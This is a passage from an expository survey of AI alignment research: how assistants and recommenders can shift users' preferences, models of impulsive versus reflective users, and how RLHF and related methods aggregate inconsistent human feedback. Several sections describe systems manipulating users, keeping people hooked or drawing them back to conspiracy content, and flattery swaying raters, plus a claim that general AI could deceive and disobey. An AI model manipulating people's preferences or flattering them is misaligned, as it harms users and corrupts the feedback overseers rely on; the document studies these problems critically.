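A system that uses the preferences a person had at the start gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it can also keep her from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifts away from them by chance, it will draw him back. Learning his preferences again every month may not help, since the system has kept him in a state in which he asks for more of the same.

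An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can even turn the person against them. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's cases, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant encourages him until he becomes a poet, and he then finds that he hates the life. It keeps encouraging him despite his objections, because it still judges by his initial preferences.

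Shortening the machine's planning horizon removes some incentives and creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, since the reward comes later. But it may show people clickbait, which gets a click now and loses their trust later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for real-time reward in a simplified setting where a person can change only once. If her average reward after the change can be higher than the best she could get without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always change her.

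The researchers argue that existing systems resemble several of the eight definitions. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks over a whole session are close to the real-time reward definition. RLHF is close to the final reward definition, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery, a confident tone or missing information may already have affected their judgement. These comparisons rely on simplifications. The researchers also built their own small examples, which prove that each definition can fail but don't measure how often it would.

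ParetoUD looks better for modest help. It works like Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, but applies to the machine's actions instead of the person's choices. Mara's assistant could still order doughnuts when the only alternative is no dinner, but it would have no guidance on choosing between the two meals.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of optimal behaviour will settle which preferences count when they change. They still think acceptable AI assistants may be possible, because people help friends whose wishes change, and they do so without a theory.

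### Governing the change itself

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this model but objects that ParetoUD would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. It treats influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and often good, as in teaching, and proposes to govern how they change. The machine still tries to improve a person's well-being, but only by policies that stay within five limits:

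- Coherence: it shouldn't create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, sense of who she is and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement: she shouldn't look back at the end and reject what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape her preferences shouldn't grow.
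- Empowerment: the less certain the machine is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The third limit has the clearest mathematics. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance between the preferences she is likely to have at time *t* with the machine and those she would have under some baseline. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t) \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t.$$

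*B* limits the total influence over the whole period. The second condition is supposed to limit how fast she changes, but as written it limits how far she is from the baseline at any moment, so it allows a small change even if it is sudden.

The budget penalises lasting changes in preferences more than brief ones, even when the lasting change is good. Suppose the assistant helps Mara lose some of her taste for doughnuts, so that from the first week she values them at 5 instead of 6. The distance is then 1 every week, so with a budget of 20 the assistant would exceed the limit in week 21, though nothing about Mara has changed since week one. A fad of the same size that lasted a single week would use up only 1. Someone who asks for help to quit smoking wants a lasting change, which is the kind this formula penalises most.

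Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a machine could satisfy it by changing the person until she approves. The limits on influence and false beliefs are meant to prevent this, but their success depends on the budget and the baseline, which *Constructive Alignment* leaves open. It suggests minimal intervention as a possible baseline in some settings, and a human tutor in education. It also concedes that comparing people with how they would have developed otherwise works badly when that path includes addiction or violence, and that designers need further moral commitments about which changes are improvements.

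So the proposal doesn't answer the question that divided the eight definitions. Its practical advantage is that a regulator or user could inspect a stated baseline and budget and object to them, which is harder when the incentive to influence people is implicit in a training method.

### Two systems in one user

The coherence limit concerns a different kind of disagreement, between things a person wants at the same moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, while she hopes he will take it away. The operators of an online platform are in a similar position, because they want to make users happy but mostly see how much they consume.

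The model divides a user into an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. She views one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1 and she moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average, and after each one she stays interested with probability *q*. Every item also takes time she could have spent on something worth *W*. If she visits the platform at all, her expected net benefit and the expected number of items she views are

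$$\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each covers the part of the visit she values. The second covers the time after she has had enough, when system 1 keeps her there. System 2 foresees this and keeps her away if the visit would leave her worse off.

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily harder to put down:

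| Chance that an item hooks system 1 | Items viewed | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that takes longer visits to mean happier users will think it is improving until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the setting that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no net benefit. Longer visits can also mean that the user is benefiting more. If nothing hooks system 1 and better content raises *q* to 0.9, she again views ten items, but now gains 10. Her visit is equally long in both cases, so the platform needs other evidence to tell them apart.

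Appealing to system 1 isn't always harmful, since some content is both hard to put down and more valuable to her. In those cases her benefit can rise with *p* up to a point and then fall.

Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the preferences of system 2, the reflective side of a person, are the person's actual ones. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is a privileged reward. The assumption is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but a system that applied it to everyone would count all unplanned fun as a loss once the user's reflective side had had enough.

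### What it takes to steer the algorithm

If a platform can't tell what its users want, the users could try to teach it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how far ahead a user must think for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the user's system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and her system 1 decides how long she then spends on it. The algorithm's only objective is to maximise the time she spends. One example is a listener who wants calm music while working but gets absorbed whenever a favourite singer comes on.

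Suppose tempting items hold her for 10 minutes on average and rewarding ones for 4, and that she always accepts the rewarding ones. If she accepts a fraction *f* of the tempting ones, each tempting recommendation earns the algorithm an average of 10*f* minutes. It will prefer to recommend rewarding items only if

$$10f < 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f < 0.4.$$

To stop the algorithm from recommending tempting items, she must accept fewer than 40% of them. Accepting only half would be a sacrifice, but the items would still bring in an average of 5 minutes each, so the algorithm would keep recommending them.

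The system also has to work out which type of user she is. At first it has information only about how common each type is. If enough users share her taste, it may start with rewarding items. If most users like the tempting items best, it will start with those whatever she plans to do, and she must give something up to show that her taste is different. In Shirali's model, users who like the tempting items best never refuse them, so one refusal is enough to show this.

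Suppose a rewarding item is worth 10 to her and a tempting one 6, and each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before. If she always accepts, she gets 6 at every step. If she refuses the first tempting item, she gets nothing now and 10 at every later step. Refusing is better when 10γ > 6, so when γ is above 0.6. Shirali expresses this as a critical horizon, the number of steps she must effectively care about. It is

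$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a},$$

where *r*<sub>b</sub> is the value of a rewarding item and *r*<sub>a</sub> that of a tempting one. Here the horizon is 10 / 4, or 2.5 steps. If the tempting item were worth 9, it would be 10 steps, because she would give up more now to gain less later. Over 100 steps in the first case, refusing once would earn her 990 and always accepting would earn her 600. A user whose horizon is too short ends up serving the algorithm's goal.

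A small, costly signal makes this easier. Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button that takes a little effort, worth *c*, to press. Users who like the tempting items have no reason to press it, so pressing it identifies her without a refusal. She can then still accept just under 40% of the tempting items, and her first step is worth about 0.4*r*<sub>a</sub> − *c* instead of nothing. The critical horizon falls to

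$$\frac{r_b-(0.4\,r_a-c)}{r_b-r_a}.$$

It falls from 2.5 steps to 2 with a tempting item worth 6 and an effort of 0.4, and from 10 steps to 7 with an item worth 9 and an effort of 0.6. The button stops helping once the effort equals the value of the tempting items she can still enjoy, which is 2.4 in the first case.

These results assume that the user knows what each item is worth to her and that the algorithm has full information about how every type of user behaves. Shirali notes that a developer could also reduce the burden by giving the algorithm a better objective, such as long-term value to the user, though the algorithm would then have to infer states of mind it can't observe.

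The model also assumes that system 2 can decide how often to refuse and keep to it. Some listeners can do this with a playlist, but Mara doesn't foresee her own changes of mind. If she planned to refuse more than six tempting recommendations out of ten, she would probably accept most of them when they appeared, and the algorithm would learn from what she accepted.

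## What alignment means for a whole population

The algorithm that recommends items to Mara also learns from what other people accept, and a single chatbot may answer millions of users. Such a system has to serve many people whose wishes conflict. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals take account of everyone it affects. If a recommendation system keeps people watching, as its operator wants, but makes them more politically polarised, it is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

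Combining preferences is difficult even when everyone is consistent, because people disagree and there is no agreed scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Irrationality makes it harder because some people have no utility function to combine, and the rest make errors at different rates, which changes how much influence each of them gets.

### Adding up utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding people's utilities together in 1955. His theorem has three premises:

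- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The preferences that guide the group's decisions satisfy them too.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones,

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x) + c.$$

If the group must also prefer any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, every weight is positive. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are, so someone still has to decide how much each person counts. But it seems to show what form a machine's objective should take, because a machine that is rational and never goes against everybody's wishes has to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

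The premise about individuals fails when people don't maximise expected utility. Korinek and Balwit note that some human behaviour may fit no utility function, because people's preferences can be incomplete or intransitive. In that case, there are no individual utility functions for the theorem to add up.

A rational agent can conflict with a population even when its members agree about everything. Suppose everyone in a town makes the common pair of choices in Allais's lottery example. No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility, so a machine that maximises expected utility must go against the whole town on at least one of them. To follow the town on both, it would have to violate the independence axiom.

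Whether the machine should give way depends on whether the townspeople are mistaken, and their agreement doesn't settle that. Asking more people brings the average closer to what they want if their errors are random, but if they share a bias, as most people do with the Linda problem, it only makes the machine more confident in the wrong answer. People can also agree because their beliefs conflict, as when two neighbours both want to go to court because each is certain of winning.

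### Circles among people and inside one person

Majorities can go round in a circle even when every voter is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century. Suppose three friends want to share a pizza with one topping:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Onions | Pineapple | Mushrooms |
| Omar | Pineapple | Mushrooms | Onions |
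| Ruth | Mushrooms | Onions | Pineapple |

Two of the three prefer onions to pineapple, two prefer pineapple to mushrooms, and two prefer mushrooms to onions. As a group, they behave like the pizza customer whose own preferences are circular.

A developer who pools anonymous answers couldn't tell the two cases apart. In data from many groups like this one, each topping beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons. Identical customers who each followed the circle two-thirds of the time would produce the same data.

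But the remedies differ. Lena, Omar and Ruth each have a utility function, so learning how much they care could break the circle. Suppose Lena values onions at 10 and pineapple at 5, Omar and Ruth value their first choices at 4 and their second choices at 2, and everyone values their third choice at 0. The totals are 12 for onions, 9 for pineapple and 6 for mushrooms, so onions win. The friends could also order three small pizzas. Neither remedy would help the circular customer, because she has no strengths of preference to add up and three pizzas would leave her with the same choice as before.

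### When steadier choosers count for more

Suppose instead that everyone has a clear preference between two chatbot replies, A and B. In this population 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, and everyone cares equally, by 1 unit. The people who prefer A choose with β = 0.5, so they pick it only 62% of the time. Those who prefer B choose with β = 3 and pick it 95% of the time. The share of comparisons that A wins is

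$$0.6 \times 0.622 + 0.4 \times 0.047 \approx 0.39.$$

A developer who fits one Boltzmann model to the pooled data will give B the higher reward and train the chatbot to produce it. If each person values her preferred reply at 1 and the other at 0, average utility will be 0.4, when it could have been 0.6.

The minority wins because the majority's answers mostly cancel out. Out of 100 answers from people who prefer A, about 62 favour A and 38 favour B, a net gain of 24 for A. For people who prefer B, 100 answers give B a net gain of 90. Each supporter of B therefore counts as much as 3.7 supporters of A, and 79% of the population would have to prefer A for A to win.

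This may not be a defect. Behaviour in the Boltzmann model depends only on β multiplied by the strength of the preference, so the data would fit equally well if everyone chose with β = 1, but supporters of B preferred it by 3 units and supporters of A preferred A by only half a unit. B would then be better on average, by 1.2 units to 0.3, and the pooled model would rank them correctly. Giving steadier raters more weight also makes sense when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a reply contains an arithmetic error.

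For matters of taste, though, people may choose erratically for reasons unrelated to how much they care. They may be tired, working in a second language, or finding the options hard to compare, like the woman with two job offers, who would lose influence because her decision was difficult. Weighting people this way is hard to defend when nobody chose to do it and the developer can't see it happening.

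An obvious fix is to estimate a separate β for each rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, describes several models that do this, but points out that one number per person is a crude summary. Someone may judge code reliably and poetry erratically. The model also needs a way to separate reliability from strength of feeling, such as test questions with known answers or an assumption that everyone cares equally.

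A developer could instead give each person one vote, after asking them enough times to learn which reply they prefer. One answer is enough to identify a supporter of B with 95% reliability, but identifying a supporter of A would take over 40 independent answers. Repeated answers are not independent, because people remember what they said before. Removing careless raters is no easier, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varies continuously across raters, with no clear split between good and bad ones.

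Scores have a similar problem. *PEBS* (2026) notes that people use a 0 to 100 scale differently, so a model that doesn't account for who gave each score treats differences in scoring habits as differences in the quality of the replies. It learns the tastes of an average rater who may not resemble any actual rater.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats differences between people and irrationality within a person as one problem. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes a rater's identity, the random errors in her judgement and the instructions she was following. If a reward model is given Mara's meals but not the time of day, her choices at noon and at three look like a disagreement between two customers.

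They prove that a standard reward model deals with hidden context by ranking replies according to their Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other replies. The reason lies in how developers fit the model. Write *p*(*a*, *b*) for the share of people who choose reply *a* over reply *b*, and *r* for the fitted reward. With unlimited data on all pairs equally, the best fit satisfies

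$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The left side is the expected number of rivals that *a* beats under the model, and the right side is the average number it beats in the data. A reply with a higher reward has a larger left side, so it also has a larger right side, which means a higher Borda count.

A Borda count records how often people prefer a reply but not how much. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, but the reply that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot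 less likely to mention it. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average utility from such comparisons alone.

Hidden context is harmless when each reply's utility varies independently and in the same way around its average, because the Borda count then ranks replies by average utility. Ordinary slips of attention may roughly meet this condition, but divided populations don't, because the people who like A more than average tend to like B less.

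*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the option with the lowest average value wins. A third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and medium ones are worth 1, but the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons.

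In another of their examples, halving the reliability of everyone's choices reverses the ranking of two replies, although nobody's preferences have changed. Half the users value the replies at 6 and 1, the other half value them at 3 and 9, and everyone values a third reply at 4. The second reply has the higher average value, 5 against 4.5, but it ranks first only when people choose less reliably. When people almost never err, the first group's 5-unit preference and the second group's 6-unit preference produce nearly the same choices. When people err more often, the difference in strength shows up in their choices, much as Chan and colleagues found for single individuals.

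Shirali and colleagues also reach Harsanyi's weighted sum by another route. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would fit the data equally well. A rule that favors the worst-off group could then pick a different reply, while a weighted sum would rank the replies the same way. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums always keep the same ranking after such additions. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward, but a developer who knows that two answers came from the same person can partly correct for the differences between people.

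Borda counts also reward dishonesty. A rater who likes A best and B second can help A by claiming that B is worse than some hopeless third reply, which lowers B's count.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted ranges did so 13% of the time when replies were compared by the low end of their ranges, with only slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that something is missing from the data, but they can't tell from it whether people disagree with each other or with themselves.

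### How much a training method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as

$$\max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest average utility any policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get half the average utility they could have had. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, everyone is a Boltzmann chooser with the same β, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

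If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$d(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The proof places one excellent option among many poor ones. Suppose β is 4.6 and 19% of people value one restaurant at 1 and every other restaurant at 0. The remaining 81% value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority choose their favourite almost every time, while the majority often make errors because their preferences are weak, so every pair of restaurants splits the vote evenly. The data therefore can't identify the special restaurant, even though it is worth 2.3 times as much on average as any other.

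Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, achieves this limit. It doesn't give each reply a score. It looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons, so for the three friends it would pick each topping a third of the time. The proof that it works is short. For any two policies *x* and *y*, with average utilities W(*x*) and W(*y*), the chance that people prefer *x*'s reply satisfies

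$$P(x \text{ beats } y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\,\big(L\,W(x) - \ell\,W(y)\big).$$

*L* is the slope of the choice curve where people are indifferent, and ℓ is its average slope from there to the largest possible difference in utility. If *x* is the NLHF policy and *y* is the policy with the highest average utility, *x* wins against *y* at least half the time, so the left side can't be negative. The average utility of *y* is therefore at most *L*/ℓ = *d*(β) times that of the NLHF policy.

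For RLHF the limit is worse. If the trained model can move as far as it likes from the original one, Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only the square of *d*(β):

| β | Chance of choosing the worst option over the best | NLHF: distortion at most | RLHF: distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 5.0 | 25 |

These guarantees get weaker as people become more reliable, again because reliable choices hide how strongly people feel.

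Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and there are three replies. Almost everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1, while 2 people in 10,000 love the second and place no value on the others. The third reply is best, but the original model hardly ever produces it, so training can only choose between the other two. If nearly all the comparisons involve the third reply, RLHF ranks the others by how often they beat it. The second beats it slightly more often because of its few fans, so RLHF picks the second, even though the first is worth 500 times as much on average.

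The example needs the third reply to appear in the data over 20,000 times as often as the others, so it is more a warning about badly matched data than a forecast. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the original model's own replies.

Their guarantee for NLHF also depends on everyone being equally irrational, that is, having the same β. With only two replies, NLHF picks whichever wins more comparisons, so it would choose B in the earlier example, just as RLHF does. The loss can be much larger. Suppose 90% of people prefer A with β = 0.1 and 10% prefer B with β = 3, all by 1 unit. B wins 52% of comparisons, so NLHF chooses it, and average utility is 0.1 when A would have given 0.9. That is a distortion of 9, even though nobody's β exceeds 3 and the formula's upper bound for β = 3 is 1.66.

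Giving different people different replies avoids some of this. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the limit *d*(β) to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the model is free to choose it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. In a test that simulated comparisons from people's real ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The theory again assumes that everyone has the same β.

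*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an algorithm to find the groups. The algorithm clusters people by how much weight they give to each of several values, then learns a policy for each cluster. It assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and that each person weighs the values consistently.

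If the machine could distinguish supporters of A from supporters of B and give each group its own reply, the difference in their reliability would no longer matter. But some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a chatbot will explain how to pick a lock. The survey on RLHF leaves open whether developers should estimate an average utility, a separate utility for each group or person, or some compromise that is robust to error.

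### Agreement and its cost

Other definitions of alignment don't ask a developer to combine everyone's preferences in advance. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, defines alignment as approximate agreement. People and machines exchange messages until, for each task, their estimates of some quantity *f* are probably close. For a person A and a robot R, the condition is

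$$P\big(\,|E_A[f] - E_R[f]| \le \varepsilon\,\big) > 1-\delta.$$

In an assistance game, *f* would be the reward that the person and the robot share. Nayebi proves that *N* agents can reach agreement on *M* tasks after a number of messages that grows no faster than

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2},$$

where *D* is the largest number of states that any task could be in. A task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. Going from 2 agents to 20 multiplies the second term by ten million.

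The agents need much of this communication because they may start with different beliefs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shown that if two agents start with the same beliefs, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on *D*. Nayebi also proves lower bounds, so a better way of exchanging messages can't remove the problem in general.

The guarantee assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, who know what information each of them might have. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi finds that agreement is still likely but takes exponentially longer. If even ideal reasoners can't agree on everything efficiently, designers should choose a few things that people and machines must agree on.

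A more basic weakness of defining alignment as agreement is that it requires a quantity *f* that everyone is trying to estimate, so it handles people who disagree about the facts better than people who want different things. The definition also doesn't require the shared estimate to be right, so a robot and a person with the same bias would agree at once.

### Letting misaligned systems compete

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a person could do well even if no available AI system is aligned with her. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each built by a drug company. Suppose there are two drugs. One model's utility is the value of the treatment, plus 2 points if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug, and the other model's utility has the same bonus for the rival drug. The average of the two utilities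 is the value of the treatment plus 1 point, whichever drug she picks, so it ranks treatments exactly as she does, even though neither model's utility does.

The general condition is that some weighted sum of the systems' utility functions, plus a constant, comes close to the user's own. Collina and colleagues prove three results from it:

- If a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to her best action, she does about as well with the competing systems in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider would gain by changing its system alone.
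- A user who reports her estimates honestly and chooses by a version of the Boltzmann formula also does nearly as well, provided that a conversation with an aligned system could teach her roughly what each action is worth.
- A user who tests all the systems and then uses only the best one does nearly as well without any condition on what the systems could teach her.

The last result has an intuitive proof. Suppose the doctor were doing worse than she could with an aligned model. Moving to the aligned outcome would raise her utility, so it would also raise the weighted sum of the providers' utilities, which means at least one provider would gain. That provider could offer the aligned model and win her business, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

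Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic by asking a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt represented a human, and up to 100 rewordings of it represented imperfect AI systems. The best weighted combination of the systems matched the "human" much better than any single system did. They found the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. These results support the idea that varied errors can cancel, but they are weaker evidence about companies, whose systems may all err in the same direction. If every provider profits when users stay online longer, every system may be too flattering, and a weighted sum with positive weights cannot remove a fault they all share.

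The boundedly rational user in these results makes noisy choices, but she has a fixed utility function and updates her beliefs correctly. Mara has neither a single ranking of her meals nor an accurate forecast of what she will do at three, so the theorem doesn't cover her. Competition also serves only the person who chooses between the systems. A landlord could use it to find the assistant that is best at evicting tenants, which Korinek and Balwit would call direct alignment without social alignment.

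### Acceptable to almost everyone

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes a weaker standard. An AI system has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily the best possible, to almost everyone who interacts with it or is affected by it. The name comes from bounded rationality, and the idea resembles satisficing.

This definition suits irrational people better than definitions based on utility. Someone who can't rank two job offers can still say that both are acceptable and that a third is not. If the supporters of A and B would each tolerate the other reply, a system can give either one without working out who cares more or who chooses more reliably. The definition could also cover the pizza customer, who might be content with any of the three toppings.

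Minai argues that nothing stronger is achievable for machines with general intelligence. To be useful, such a machine must be able to set its own subgoals, invent plans and keep learning, and those abilities would also let it deceive and disobey. He concludes that people should expect it to behave no better than well-behaved humans and trained animals. His argument is about what is feasible, and it doesn't prove that any method of building a machine would meet even the weaker standard. The comparison with humans also understates the risk, because a fault in a widely used model can affect millions of people on the same day, far more than the people around her whom one person's lapse affects.

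The definition also leaves open how many exceptions "almost" allows. If "almost everyone" means 99% of ten million users, the system could behave unacceptably towards 100,000 people every time they used it, and they could all belong to the same minority. "Almost always" also doesn't account for severity, since a rude reply and fatal medical advice each count as one lapse.
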